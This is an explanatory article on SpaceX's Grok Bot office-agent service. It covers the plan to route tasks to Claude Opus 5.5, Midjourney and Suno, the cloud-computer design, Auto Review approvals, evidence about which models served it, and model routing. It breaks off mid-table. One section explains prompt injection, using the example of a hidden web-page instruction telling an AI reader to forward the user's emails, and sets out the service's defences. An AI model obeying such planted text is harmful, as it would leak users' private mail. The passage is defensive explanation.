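# Grok Bot's use of Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno

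## What Musk announced and what Grok Bot is

Grok Bot is an AI service from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, which also owns the AI business that Musk founded as xAI. People give office work to a "Bot" by messaging it as they would a colleague. The Bot signs into their email and other accounts and does the work on a computer in the cloud. SpaceX released the service in beta, an early test version, on 11 August 2026.

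On 7 October 2026, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX would now use the best AI model for each task, including models from other companies. He named three outside products: Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic; Midjourney, which generates images; and Suno, which generates music. Anthropic competes with SpaceX in AI and also rents computing power from it to run Claude.

### Grok Bot and the Grok chatbot

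SpaceX makes a family of language models called Grok, and released Grok 4.7 in September 2026. It runs a chatbot also called Grok, which people use on X, on the web and in a mobile app. Grok Bot is a separate service with its own app.

The chatbot answers questions, while Grok Bot is an agent, a language model that works towards a goal in repeated steps using tools such as a web browser or a terminal (a window for typing commands). If someone asks about an unpaid invoice, a chatbot might draft a reminder for them to copy and send. An agent with the right access can open the inbox, find the invoice, check whether the money has arrived and send a reminder if it hasn't, looking at the result of each step before taking the next. eWeek's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Runs Workplace Tasks on Its Own Cloud Computer* (2026) drew the same contrast between answering prompts and carrying out work at the launch.

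SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) describes Bots that share a computer in the cloud, so a job continues after the user closes their laptop. The Bots sign into apps and websites as a person would, so they can also work with services that have no good API (application programming interface), the channel through which one company's software sends requests to another's. A user can teach a Bot a job by doing it once while the Bot follows along. The Bot then saves the steps as a routine and repeats them. Several Bots can work in parallel or talk in a group chat, and some SpaceX staff put one Bot in charge of the others.

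The company's examples come from its own offices. A sales Bot updated customer records with notes from calls and drafted follow-up messages. An operations Bot found seats for new staff and processed invoices that arrived in Gmail. An engineering Bot reproduced a software bug, filed a ticket and passed the repair to a second Bot. The launch post also includes testimonials from people identified only by first name and department. One claims to be two or three times as efficient because the Bot works without anyone checking it. The company published no measurements to support this advertising claim.

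At first only subscribers to SuperGrok Heavy, Cursor Ultra and Cursor Teams Premium could use the beta, on desktop computers and iPhones, while larger companies could join a waiting list. Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot work assistant* put the starting price at $120 a month. Access had widened by October. *머스크 그록 봇, 모든 봇을 경쟁사 클로드 오푸스 5.5로 구동…미드저니·Suno도 거명* (송, 2026), an article for the Korean news site Wikitree, reported that Grok Bot came with SuperGrok and most paid Cursor plans, and that SpaceX did not sell it separately. The company had also quickly added features that let Bots make slide decks and take voice calls, and from late September a team could publish a shared Bot for colleagues to use in the app or in Slack. SpaceX had also begun offering to handle customer-support tickets, from $0.20 each.

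The service is still fairly small. 송 cites a Bloomberg figure, reported by the technology site tbreak, of 418,000 users in the week to 14 September. Muse, a competing agent from Meta, reportedly has more than 3 million. Distrust is one obstacle for all such products. Constantin (2026), in *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*, cites a Business Insider report on early users who had deleted their personal agents over privacy worries. One interviewee still used Grok Bot but had not connected it to his email, so he could not use much of what SpaceX advertises.

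### xAI, SpaceXAI, SpaceXSI and Cursor

xAI, SpaceXAI and SpaceXSI are successive names for one business. Musk started xAI in 2023 to compete with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In 2026 he folded it into SpaceX, and Republic World's *Musk Says xAI Will Be Dissolved as Separate Company* reported that its products would move under the name SpaceXAI. The next change came within months, as Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, pointed out. On 4 October, three days before the announcement about Claude, a user on X asked Musk about renaming the unit SpaceXSI, and Musk replied: "Yes, we will make that change." The new letters follow President Trump's push to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". According to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026), Musk gave no timetable, and the unit's account on X still had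 the old name when the story appeared. The company's documents have since adopted SpaceXSI. In the press all three names remain in use, sometimes within a single article.

Cursor, whose legal name is Anysphere, makes AI tools for programmers. It was a separate company until SpaceX completed its purchase in the same week as the Grok Bot launch, according to the newsletter The Signal. Cursor had a large part in the product from the start. SpaceXAI's launch post describes Grok Bot as an internal prototype that became popular across the company, but leaves out who built it. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports that Cursor was developing Grok Bot in the weeks before the launch, while SpaceX was still buying the company. Constellation Research said Grok Bot was apparently the first product of the combination. This explains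 why a Cursor subscription gives access to Grok Bot, and why some of Grok Bot's documentation is on Cursor's website.

### The post of 7 October

In a two-sentence announcement, Musk said that "@SpaceX will use the best back end model for any given task", and gave Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney, Suno and "other leading APIs" as examples. He promised users "whatever is most likely to give you the best outcome".

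The back end is the part of a service that users do not see, so the app Musk described could keep looking the same while another company's model produced the answer. He evidently used "leading APIs" to mean models that their makers offer to other businesses through an API, usually for a fee. SpaceX's software sends a request to such a model and gets back text, an image or music, but SpaceX does not receive a copy of the model.

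Choosing a model for "any given task" also requires a router, which is software that decides which model should handle a request and sends it there. Musk did not use the word in the announcement, but about eight hours later he wrote in a second post that simple questions would go to small models and complex ones to large models.

Musk did not define "best", which could mean the most accurate, the fastest or the most reliable over a long job. His sentence was also about SpaceX and did not mention Grok Bot. Constantin and other reporters took the post to be about Grok Bot, and a member of the Grok Bot team confirmed the same day that it uses Claude, so that reading is safe. It is unclear whether the promise extends to the Grok chatbot.

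Musk published the post at 06:46 UTC on 7 October, which was 11:46 pm on 6 October in California. This time comes from the post's ID, in which X encodes the time of posting. 송 found that the site Teslanorth had timed the post at 11:46 pm on 6 October, while tbreak dated it to 7 October. Neither gave a time zone, but the two accounts agree once the time difference is taken into account.

Constantin, citing the newspaper City AM, writes that users had reported trouble reaching Grok itself through its mobile and web services on 6 October, and adds that SpaceXAI gave no official cause. Constantin mentions these reports alongside the announcement but does not connect the two. Constantin and *Grok Bot Is Now a Model Router as SpaceX Continues to Pivot* (Dellinger, 2026) both attribute the news of the plan to Musk's post, and neither cites an earlier press report.

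The post reached a large audience. By Teslanorth's count, which 송 passes on, it had 35.9 million views and more than 4,500 replies. Many of the practical questions about the change have no answer in it:

- Musk gave no starting date. "Going forward" could mean that same night or some weeks later.
- He did not assign tasks to models, as Constantin noted at the time. With images and music the likely division is easy to guess. With text it is harder, because SpaceX's own Grok models do the same kind of work as Claude. Dellinger presumes that Grok 4.7 remains one of the options, but Musk did not confirm it.
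- He did not mention prices, or whether a job would use up more of a subscriber's allowance when an outside model did it. The difference could be large. Companies charge for language models by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. In August, according to The Signal, Grok 4.6 cost $2 per million tokens of input and $6 per million of output, against $10 and $50 for Anthropic's Fable 5. At those rates a job in which the model reads 100,000 tokens and writes 5,000 costs 23 cents with Grok 4.6 and $1.25 with Fable 5.
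- He set out no terms for customers' data. Some of the replies asked what happens to private information when a Grok Bot conversation goes to an outside company such as Anthropic, and some users wanted a way to opt out. Musk offered no real explanation, 송 reported.
- He referred to no agreement with Anthropic, Midjourney or Suno.

### "Will use" and "now uses"

Musk wrote in the future tense, but much of the coverage described the change in the present tense. Constantin's headline used "will use". Dellinger, who reads the move as part of a turn by SpaceX towards selling AI infrastructure, used "Is Now a Model Router" in the headline and "Grok now speaks Claude" underneath, which also blurs the distinction between Grok Bot and the chatbot. The Korean article's headline went furthest, describing every Bot as already running on Claude Opus 5.5.

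There was some basis for the present tense. On the day of the announcement, a member of the Grok Bot team who posts on X as Lauren (@poteto) wrote that all Bots ran on Opus 5.5. Lauren added that a Bot could start a Cloud Agent, a separate coding agent from Cursor, with any of Cursor's models. The site 9to5Mac, as 송 relays it through tbreak, likewise reported that Grok Bot could use Opus 5.5 from 7 October. Lauren works on the product, so Lauren's statement is better evidence of what was running that day than a promise from the head of the company. But if every Bot runs on the same model, Grok Bot isn't picking the best model for each task as promised, at least for the main work of reading, planning and deciding what to do next. Both statements can be true if Opus 5.5 does that main work and a Bot uses other models for particular jobs, such as making a picture or writing a piece of code.

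Constantin opens by saying that Grok Bot will "no longer run only on SpaceX's own AI models", which assumes that it ran only on them until October. SpaceX had not publicly established this. At the launch, Constellation Research said the company did not appear to have disclosed which models the service used. Without knowing the original models, it is hard for outsiders to tell when SpaceX changed them.

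In *Grok Bot and Claude* (2026), The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run site that audits news stories, checked 13 headlines about the announcement against the evidence and rated 7 supported, 5 stretched and 1 unsupported. One example of overreach was Android Headlines' claim that Claude would handle "heavy reasoning and coding", a division of labour that appears in none of the documents the site had collected. The exact tally deserves little weight because the judge was an AI model, Claude Opus 5, whose maker is a party to the story.

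The site's search of the product documents is more useful. It found a help article from Cursor that says Grok Bot works by routing tasks to models, including Claude. The product's changelog, where SpaceX lists new features, has no entry for the change, and its newest entry at the time, for version 0.68.1, did not contain the words Claude, Opus, Anthropic or model. On 8 October, two days before the audit came out, 송 wrote that there was no official product page and that the only public evidence was posts by Musk and a member of staff. The help article has no date, so it is unclear whether Cursor published or rewrote it in those two days or whether it was already there and had gone unnoticed.

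A staff member's post and an undated help page support the claim that Grok Bot already uses Claude. Lauren's statement did not cover Midjourney or Suno, and a headline saying that Grok Bot already used all three reported Musk's plan as if SpaceX had carried it out.

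## How Grok Bot carries out a task

Grok Bot does most of its work outside the app. The app sends each message to Cursor's servers, which select an AI model and direct the work on a cloud computer reserved for that user. *Grok Bot security*, SpaceXAI's guide for company administrators, describes this design and was last updated on 23 November 2026.

### From message to result

In the unpaid invoice example, a user writes, "Has Harper Ltd paid its September invoice? If not, send a reminder." The app sends this message to Cursor's servers. Cursor's *Grok Bot for Teams and Enterprise* describes the apps as "thin clients", meaning they show the chat and collect approvals while the work runs elsewhere.

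On the servers, any rules from the user's employer apply, and Cursor selects a model to read the message. According to xAI's *Frequently asked questions*, the user has no model picker, and the model can differ from one request to the next.

The model cannot open an inbox by itself. It produces a tool call, a structured instruction such as "search Gmail for Harper Ltd", and other software carries it out. The result then goes back to the model. The invoice job might run like this:

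1. The model calls for a search of the user's Gmail, which finds the invoice.
2. The model calls for the user's accounting website in the browser. The page shows no payment.
3. The model calls for a reminder to go out by email. Auto Review, a separate model that checks actions before they run, may ask the user to approve this one.
4. Gmail confirms that the email has gone, and the model tells the user.

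One message has led to at least four model calls. Cursor's *OpenTelemetry Export Wire Reference*, a manual for companies that log their Bots' activity, describes the same structure. Cursor groups model calls and tool calls under a "turn", the round of work that a message or a scheduled job starts. This makes xAI's word "request" ambiguous. It could mean the user's message, in which case one model handles all four steps, or a single model call, in which case Cursor could switch models halfway through the job.

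A Bot normally uses a connected app for services such as Gmail, Slack and Notion. The app gives it a set of defined operations. Many of these apps use MCP (Model Context Protocol), a common standard for linking models to outside tools. xAI's *Use the computer and apps* recommends connected apps over websites because they are more reliable than clicking through pages. If a service has no connected app, the Bot uses the browser and, if necessary, works from screenshots by clicking and typing.

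In both cases the Bot normally acts through the user's own account. Its Slack messages appear under the user's name, and it cannot edit a spreadsheet that the user can only view. The access tokens for connected apps, which prove that the user has given permission, stay on Cursor's servers, and the model receives only what the app returns. On websites, the system fills in saved passwords without showing them to the model. However, when the user chats in the app, the Bot can read a saved payment card's number and security code and enter them at checkout. The user has to take over for passkeys, single sign-on and any CAPTCHA the Bot can't solve.

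Jobs can also get stuck. Cursor has a detector for Bots that keep repeating the same output or tool call, and records when a website's defences against automated visitors block the browser. The user can step in at any point, because a new message takes priority over background work. Cursor's *Work with Grok Bot* warns that stopping a Bot does not undo what it has already done.

### The shared computer

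The hosted computer is a Firecracker microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel and memory. Each user has their own, hosted in the United States, and cannot reach anyone else's. SpaceXAI has not published the machine's specification, but Daily Dose of Data Science reports that one user inspected it and found Debian Linux, about eight virtual processors, around 16 GB of memory and no graphics chip. If this is right, the machine can handle a browser and office files but not a large AI model, which is consistent with the models running elsewhere.

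Files, browser sessions and logins persist between tasks. An idle computer hibernates and resumes later. When Cursor rebuilds the machine for a major update or a reset, it restores saved files and logins but not programs that a Bot had installed. Very recent changes can also be lost if Cursor cannot reach the machine to save them first. Conversations are stored outside the computer, so deleting every file on it does not delete them. Each Bot also keeps a memory of the user's preferences, useful facts and summaries of past work.

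The user's files, logins and chat history are separate from the model, so Cursor can switch to another company's model without the user losing them. However, the new model may interpret the same notes differently.

Each of a user's personal Bots has its own screen on the shared computer, where it can do only one job at a time. The Bots share files and signed-in accounts, so if someone signs into the company bank for a finance Bot, their marketing Bot can use the same session. xAI tells users not to treat separate Bots as a security boundary, and Cursor suggests a separate user account for work that needs its own logins. Team Bots, which colleagues share, usually work on the computer of whoever is asking in a private chat, but have their own computer in a Slack channel.

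A Bot can also run commands on the user's own Mac or PC, but by default it must ask each time.

### Subagents and Cloud Agents

Bots can pass work to each other by message or share it in a group chat of two to six. A Bot can also start a subagent, a temporary helper that takes on part of the job and reports back. According to Cursor's logs, a computer-use subagent does the clicking and typing on the screen. Other subagents run in the background, and their results can reach the Bot in a later turn. Subagents make their own model calls, but neither xAI nor Cursor specifies whether a subagent gets the same model as the Bot that started it.

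The Cloud Agents that Bots start for coding run on separate computers and have a separate model setting. A company's administrators can stop Bots from using them. In *Query about Grok Bot Cursor Agent Usage and Model Selection*, a thread on Cursor's forum, HarryMunro asked whether users could set the model. Cursor replied that these agents run in the user's own Cursor account, with their own usage allowance, and use the user's Cloud Agent default if the Bot names no model. Cursor's *Cloud Agents settings* gives the same rule for Cloud Agents in general.

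The user can pick a different model by changing the default in the Cloud Agent settings or by naming a model in the chat, for instance by writing "start a Cloud Agent with Opus 5.5 to fix the login page". The Bot passes the name along. Grok Bot users generally cannot choose their language model, but they can for coding.

The setting may not always work. In a forum bug report, *Cloud Agent ignores selected model (Grok 4.5) and switched to Opus 4.8*, a user says a Cloud Agent ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 even though the user had chosen Grok 4.5 for the session and as the default. The report concerns older models and an agent the user had set up directly, so it is weak evidence about agents that a Bot starts.

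### Auto Review

Auto Review is meant to let a Bot take routine steps but stop it before risky ones. When Cursor launched an earlier version for its code editor in June 2026, it explained that asking permission for everything is itself dangerous, because people stop reading the prompts carefully.

The reviewer covers terminal commands, calls to connected apps, and clicking and typing on the computer. It also covers changes to routines (saved jobs that run on a schedule or after an event) and the launch of subagents and Cloud Agents. There are three possible outcomes:

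- The action goes ahead, as most do.
- The action waits for the user. An approval card shows what the Bot wants to do, and the user can allow it once, always allow similar actions, or refuse.
- Auto Review denies the action.

xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*, which is for ordinary users, mentions only the first two. Cursor's logging manual suggests how the accounts fit together. When the reviewer refuses an action, the system normally puts the question to the user, and if there is nobody to ask, the refusal stands. The same applies if the reviewer crashes or takes too long, since the system counts this as a refusal too.

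A card in an ordinary chat waits until the user answers or sends a new message. A card from a routine or other background work expires after 30 minutes, and the Bot does not take the action. Users can also write rules in plain language, such as "Ask first before sending any external email". An "Ask first" rule always stops a matching action, even if another rule allows it.

According to xAI, Auto Review does not check some of a Bot's actions, such as writing to memory and changing most settings. A saved payment card fills in at checkout without a separate approval each time. Auto Review is on by default, but users can turn it off unless their employer enforces it through an Enterprise plan. Unless Auto Review is enforced, shared Bots also run without it in chats where nobody can answer an approval card.

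The reviewer can also be wrong. Cursor warned in *Auto-review Run Mode*, its announcement of the editor version, that the model sometimes allows actions it should block and blocks actions it should allow, and called it "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". xAI advises Grok Bot users to combine Auto Review with limited access and clear instructions. The Grok Bot documents do not name the reviewing model. For the editor version, Cursor said in a reply in *Auto-review stays greyed out even with BYOK off* that only a couple of models it hosts could do the reviewing.

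### Hostile instructions in web pages

An agent that reads web pages and emails can come across text meant to manipulate it. A supplier's website might contain a hidden instruction for any AI reader to forward the user's last ten emails to a stranger. This attack, called prompt injection, works if the model treats the instruction as if it came from the user.

As a defence, Grok Bot marks outside content as untrusted data before the model reads it, and labels messages in a Bot's own inbox as coming from the user or from someone else. Auto Review then compares the Bot's actions with what the user asked for in their own messages. Text from a web page does not count as a request, so forwarding the emails should at least trigger an approval card. Approvals and the isolation of each user's computer also protect the user. Enterprise customers can also restrict which sites a Bot may reach, and can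 screen text before it goes to the model.

xAI states that these measures "reduce, but do not eliminate" the risk, and gives no figures on how often attacks succeed. The label on outside content helps only if the model heeds it, and some models may do so more reliably than others. A change of model could therefore make Grok Bot safer or less safe even if every other defence stays the same. Teams that set no network policy allow their Bots to reach any site. And because isolation protects only other users, a Bot that falls for an attack can still reach any account its owner has left signed in on the shared computer.

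### Illustration: a promotional video

In this hypothetical example, a bakery owner writes to a Bot: "Make a 20-second video about our new rye loaf from the photos in my Google Drive. Write the copy, make a cover image and add music. Show me before you post it."

| Step | What happens | Model choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan | A model reads the message and breaks the job into parts. | The language model that runs the Bot |
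| 2. Fetch the photos | The Google Drive app copies them to the hosted computer. | The model behind Auto Review, for this and later actions that it checks |
| 3. Write the copy | A model writes a slogan and captions. | The language model from step 1, or another one |
| 4. Make the cover | A model generates a picture from a description. | An image model |
| 5. Add music | A model generates a 20-second track. | A music model |
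| 6. Animate the captions (optional) | The Bot starts a Cloud Agent to write the code. | The model the owner named, or their Cloud Agent default |
| 7. Assemble the video | An ordinary program in the terminal joins the photos, captions and music. | None for the program itself; a language model writes the command |
| 8. Check the result | A model looks at frames from the video and corrects mistakes. | A model that can interpret images |
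| 9. Post it | The Bot shows the owner the video and waits for approval. | None for the wait; a language model writes the message |

If all Bots still run on Opus 5.5, as Lauren wrote in October, steps 1, 3, 7, 8 and 9 probably all use the same language model. The cover and the music need specialised generators, and Musk named Midjourney and Suno for these. The owner can set the model directly only in step 6.

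If the owner wanted video instead of photos, the job would also need a video model. If the hosted computer has no graphics chip, it could hardly generate the video itself, so Grok Bot would have to send the request to an outside service or to one of SpaceX's own models.

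## Which models have run Grok Bot since its launch

Grok Bot was probably using Claude by the end of August, more than five weeks before Musk's announcement. One customer's usage record from that time lists requests to Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, and a Cursor employee wrote that Grok Bot had picked both. In October a member of the Grok Bot team said all Bots ran on the newer Opus 5.5. SpaceXAI's current documents allow for its own models and outside ones, but do not name any.

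Much of the October coverage gave a simpler account. Constantin wrote as if Grok Bot had run only on SpaceX's own models until then. Hall's 9to5Mac article, *Grok Bot just got a lot smarter thanks to Anthropic's Claude* (2026), reported that Claude would now supply the intelligence "instead of SpaceXAI/Cursor's less capable models". To test that account, one has to know which model answered a given request (the serving model). This is hard to find out from outside because Cursor picks the model on its servers and can change it without updating the app.

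### The hidden list of 33 models

In August the website RuntimeWire inspected version 0.16.0 of the Grok Bot app and found a model picker, hidden from users, that listed 33 models from SpaceXAI and its competitors. RuntimeWire cautioned that a model's presence on the list does not prove that it ever served a request.

The picker may be left over from Cursor's code editor, which has a visible model selector with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google alongside Cursor's own. Cursor was also developing Grok Bot, so its programmers could have reused code from the editor and hidden the parts they did not need. Staff could also have used the picker for testing. In either case, the list makes it less likely that Cursor designed the app for Grok models alone, but it does not show which models were running.

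### The August usage log

Cursor's usage records are better evidence, because they list requests that models actually handled. In *Grok Bot draining Cursor credit pool* (2026), a thread on Cursor's forum, a user called zayadur complained that their prepaid Cursor credits were shrinking while a Bot worked on a long task. Their account showed many requests to two models they had not chosen:

- **claude-opus-5-thinking-low** is Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. "Thinking" means that the model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and "low" presumably keeps that work short.
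- **cursor-grok-4.6-high-fast** is SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6, apparently set to think for longer and to run at a faster speed.

The requests alternated between the two, and the credits stopped shrinking whenever zayadur stopped the Bot.

The thread probably began between 29 August and 1 September. zayadur was using version 0.30.0 of the app, which came out on 29 August according to Tech Dev Notes' release record, *Grok Bot Desktop Stable* (2026). Another user posted a screenshot dated 1 September later in the thread. Anthropic did not release Opus 5.5 until late September, which explains why the log shows Opus 5.

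Other users had similar records. One reported that Grok Bot had used 52 million Claude Opus tokens by the time they reached 38% of their weekly allowance. Agents use tokens quickly because the model usually rereads the conversation at every step, but 52 million tokens would still cover about 520 model calls of 100,000 tokens each, so Grok Bot relied on Claude substantially for at least this user.

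### The Bot or a Cloud Agent?

These requests might have come from Cloud Agents that the Bots had started. If so, the log would show that Grok Bot could hand coding jobs to Claude, but the Bots themselves might still have run only on Grok.

A Cursor employee with the username mohitjain replied that there were "No cloud agents involved" and that Grok Bot picks these models "server-side", so they appear even if the user never selected them. He said the charges arose because the user had used up their weekly Grok Bot allowance and further work was drawing on their Cursor credits.

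The explanation of the charges was wrong. zayadur replied that the credits had been falling while plenty of the weekly allowance was left, and mohitjain accepted this. He then explained that some kinds of Cursor use, including Cloud Agents, draw on credits directly, while a Bot's subagents use the weekly allowance. Cloud Agents might therefore have made the requests after all, though he did not say that they had, and he did not withdraw his statement that Grok Bot picks the two models.

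zayadur denied starting any Cloud Agents and had not used Cursor at all while trying out Grok Bot. A Bot can start one on its own initiative, so the denial does not settle the matter. Cloud Agents do leave a trace, however. In the thread that HarryMunro started, Cursor staff explained that users can see and manage them in their Cursor account, next to the agents they start themselves.

The model names also suggest that the Bot was responsible. zayadur wrote that 99% of their Cursor chats and Cloud Agents used Grok 4.6 on the "Extra High Fast" setting. A Cloud Agent uses the account's default model unless the Bot names another, so the log would probably have shown that setting. Instead it showed Grok 4.6 on "high" and a Claude model that zayadur did not use. A Cloud Agent could have been responsible only if the Bot had named both models.

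Some evidence, however, points to Cloud Agents. A third user saw a few requests to Opus 5 on a "high" setting and thought they had begun when the Bot was working on a coding project, the sort of job a Bot might give to a Cloud Agent. Cloud Agents would also make the charges easier to explain, since they are supposed to draw on credits and Bots with allowance left are not. But a billing fault would explain the charges equally well, and one user later wrote that Cursor had fixed the problem "few days ago".

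The Bot's own system probably made the Claude requests in zayadur's log, but the log does not show what Claude was doing. Opus 5 could have been running the Bot, helping as a subagent or checking actions for Auto Review. A handful of complaints is also not enough to establish how many users were getting Claude, or whether the Bot had used it since the launch.

It is harder to tell which models ran Grok Bot in September. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.7 that month, and 송 cites a report from tbreak that the company had trained it to understand Grok Bot's harness, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its instructions. SpaceXAI evidently meant Grok 4.7 to work in Grok Bot, but this does not show how many requests the model served before October.

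### The switch to Opus 5.5

The first sign of the new model from inside the Grok Bot team was a post by Lauren, which Hall embedded. It begins "Grok Bot is getting an upgrade!" and continues with a link. The post's ID dates it to 07:05 UTC on 7 October, 19 minutes after Musk's post. It was just after midnight in California, so the team had probably prepared the change in advance.

That sentence does not mention Claude. 송 states more specifically that all Bots ran on Opus 5.5, and attributes this to Lauren's posts on X the same day. 송 took this to mean that Claude had become the basic engine of every Bot, rather than a specialist that Bots call on occasionally. This is a natural reading, because Lauren described the models for Cloud Agents separately.

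The 9to5Mac article was published about eight hours after Lauren's post and relies on it, so it is not independent confirmation. Hall also describes the change in three different ways: Grok Bot "now" uses Opus 5.5 (in a subheading), an upgrade "will see" Claude used (in the text below it), and Grok Bot can use the model "as of today" (in a later sentence). Even if Grok Bot can use the model, it may not use it for every request.

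Users also may not all have received Opus 5.5 at the same time. "Is getting an upgrade" would fit a change that was still under way. SpaceXAI does introduce some features gradually, as xAI's *Settings and notifications* says that the options in the app depend on the user's account and on the rollout. Cursor could likewise have moved users to Opus 5.5 one group at a time. In that case, two people who gave their Bots the same task on 7 October could have received answers from different models.

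### The changelog and the help pages

The changelog still had no entry for the switch to Claude when The Stochastic Parrot published its audit on 10 October, three days after the announcement. The Grok Bot team records much smaller changes there. 송 found entries for searching Gmail's spam folder and for enlarging the Bots' screen from 1280×800 to 1920×1200 pixels.

The changelog's omission of the switch is weak evidence against it. The app went from version 0.30.0 at the end of August to 0.68.1 by 10 October, but none of these versions needed to contain the new model, which runs on other computers. The changelog is a good record of the app's features, but if Cursor had changed models several times in August and September, it would not have shown those changes either.

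The help pages have become more explicit about models over time. An undated version of xAI's *Grok Bot security FAQ*, apparently an early one, says only that Cursor manages model selection. Cursor's *Grok Bot security FAQ*, also undated, says that Grok Bot uses xAI's own models and "may use third-party models". It refers readers to a help entry called "Which AI models power Grok Bot?", which may be the article in which The Stochastic Parrot found Claude.

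Cursor's FAQ presents SpaceXAI's models as the norm and outside models as a possibility. Lauren described nearly the reverse, with an outside model running every Bot. The FAQ may predate the switch, or Cursor may have chosen the word "may" to cover any model it decides to use. Companies often write such pages for customers' lawyers and security staff, who need to know what the service is allowed to do.

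### The models in use by December

xAI states in its security guide, updated on 23 November, that each request goes either to one of its own models or to a model from an outside provider. The provider must be on Cursor's list of subprocessors, the companies that handle customer data on Cursor's behalf. The mix of models can change, and xAI does not guarantee a fixed set of vendors.

This is hard to reconcile with Lauren's statement if it is read literally, to mean that every request in Grok Bot went to Opus 5.5. Both can be true if Opus 5.5 runs the Bots and SpaceXAI's models do supporting jobs, such as running subagents. Alternatively, Cursor may have changed the mix again between 7 October and 23 November, which nothing in the guide prevented.

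Customers can no longer settle the question as zayadur did, because the usage pages now group all this activity as Grok Bot usage, without separating it by model. That leaves the following picture for each family of models:

- **Claude.** Opus 5.5 is the last Claude model that a member of the team publicly connected with Grok Bot in these statements. Cursor could move Bots to a newer one without changing the app or the security guide, so the silence of both is no sign that Opus 5.5 is still in place.
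- **Grok.** SpaceXAI's own models remain among the options, but the guide does not specify a version. Grok 4.7 is the likeliest candidate, since the company reportedly trained it for this purpose. Cursor also counts Grok 4.6, Grok 4.5 and its own Composer 2.5 as first-party models in its general catalogue.
- **GPT.** OpenAI's models are doubtful. On 3 September the market-research firm IDC (2026) described OpenAI's decision to withdraw its models from use that Cursor manages. Programmers could still connect their own OpenAI accounts to Cursor, but Grok Bot depends on Cursor to select and pay for its models. A complete withdrawal would therefore probably have ruled out GPT.

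Cursor's catalogue still offers OpenAI's models, which complicates the last point. The catalogue includes Grok 4.7, so Cursor must have updated it after IDC's article or shortly before. OpenAI may have delayed or limited the withdrawal. But the catalogue lists what Cursor's customers can choose in the editor, and a GPT model's presence there does not mean that Grok Bot uses it. The catalogue matters more for Cloud Agents, which according to Lauren can run on any model Cursor has.

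IDC also predicted that losing OpenAI would make Cursor more dependent on Anthropic. Five weeks later SpaceX made an Anthropic model central to Grok Bot, which fits the prediction, although neither Musk nor Lauren gave OpenAI's withdrawal as a reason.

### What changed in October

The most likely sequence is that Cursor was already sending some Grok Bot requests to Claude in August, and in October made a newer Claude model the main one for all Bots. On that reading Musk announced a much larger role for Claude, not its first appearance. The parts of this account are not equally secure:

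| Claim about October | Certainty | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Bot used Claude for the first time | Probably false | The August log lists Claude requests, and Cursor staff attributed them to Grok Bot. |
| Opus 5.5 began serving Grok Bot on about 7 October | Very likely | A member of the team said so that day, and the model was only about two weeks old. |
| Opus 5.5 became the main model for every Bot | Likely | This rests on Lauren's statement, with no usage records to confirm it. |
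| All users switched on the same day | Unknown | The statements do not establish how the change reached users. |
| Grok Bot stopped using SpaceXAI's own models | Doubtful | The November security guide still includes them. |

An October usage record listing requests by model, like zayadur's from August, would settle most of these points. Cursor has such records for every account.

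## How a router chooses a model

Musk gave only one rule for choosing between models. In his second post of 7 October, which Dellinger quotes, he wrote that simple questions "will route to small, fast models" and that questions "with complex answers" will go to large ones. Large models usually do better on hard problems, but they cost more and reply more slowly. Musk did not name a vendor in the post, as The Stochastic Parrot noted, so "large" could mean Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 or both.

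Musk did not explain how the router would estimate difficulty. He referred to the complexity of the answer, but a router normally has to pick a model before there is an answer, and the wording of a question may not show how much work it requires. A short question such as "Has Harper Ltd paid its September invoice?" takes one search if the payment is in the accounts under the invoice number, but much more searching if Harper paid in three instalments from another company's account.

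The rule also doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be. Paying a $50,000 bill is as simple as paying a $50 bill, but most people would want a more reliable model for the larger one. The rule doesn't quite match Musk's first post either, in which he promised whichever model was most likely to give the best outcome. A large model can usually do a simple job too, so the main reasons to use a small one are speed and cost, which Musk didn't mention in that post.

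### Fixed rules, predictors and cascades

The simplest router looks up each type of work in a table. Someone tests the models on each type in advance and records which one does best. Sending picture requests to Midjourney and music requests to Suno would need little more than this.

A table can work well for text too. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (Lee, 2026) tested 14 models, including Grok 4.6 and Claude Opus 5, on 294 questions. The questions covered seven types of task, such as maths, coding and tool calls, in English, Korean and Hindi. The best single model got 245 right for $7.69, while using a fixed table to choose the model got 262 right for $3.33. But Lee built the table from the same questions used to test it, so it would probably do worse on new ones. Lee also ran the whole experiment twice with identical settings, and 5.4% of the results changed between right and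 wrong, so a router's lead of a point or two may be due to chance.

A trained predictor looks at the individual request as well as its type:

1. The developers give many sample tasks to every model and record which ones succeed.
2. They train a small program on these records to estimate each model's chance of success on a new request.
3. When a request arrives, the program makes its estimates, and the router weighs them against the models' costs and picks one.

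RouteLLM, an early predictor from 2024, was trained on people's preferences between answers and chose between one strong model and one weak one. Newer predictors choose among more models. Microsoft describes its router as a lightweight model trained on hundreds of thousands of examples, from simple prompts to complex agent work.

A cascade avoids some of the guesswork by trying the cheap model first. If the answer passes a check, the user gets it. Otherwise, the task goes to a stronger model. The check might be a set of software tests, a second model that grades the answer, or the first model's own confidence. FrugalGPT popularised cascades in 2023.

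Cascades suit answers that nobody has acted on yet. For example, a stronger model can rewrite a cheap model's draft email if the draft fails a check, but it can only send a follow-up if the cheap model has already sent the email.

### When the large model is worth its price

A common rule for this decision is to choose the model with the highest value of:

**(chance of success × value of success) − cost**

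Suppose, for illustration, that a small model succeeds 90% of the time and costs $0.02 per job, while a large one succeeds 97% of the time and costs $0.30. The large model adds 7 percentage points of success for an extra $0.28, so it is the better choice when a successful job is worth more than $0.28 ÷ 0.07, or $4.

A cascade can do better than both by running the small model on every job and the large one only on the 10% that fail the check. With a perfect, free checker, the average cost is $0.02 + (10% × $0.30) = $0.05. If the large model can do everything the small one can, the cascade succeeds 97% of the time.

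| Value of success | Small model | Large model | Cascade with a perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|
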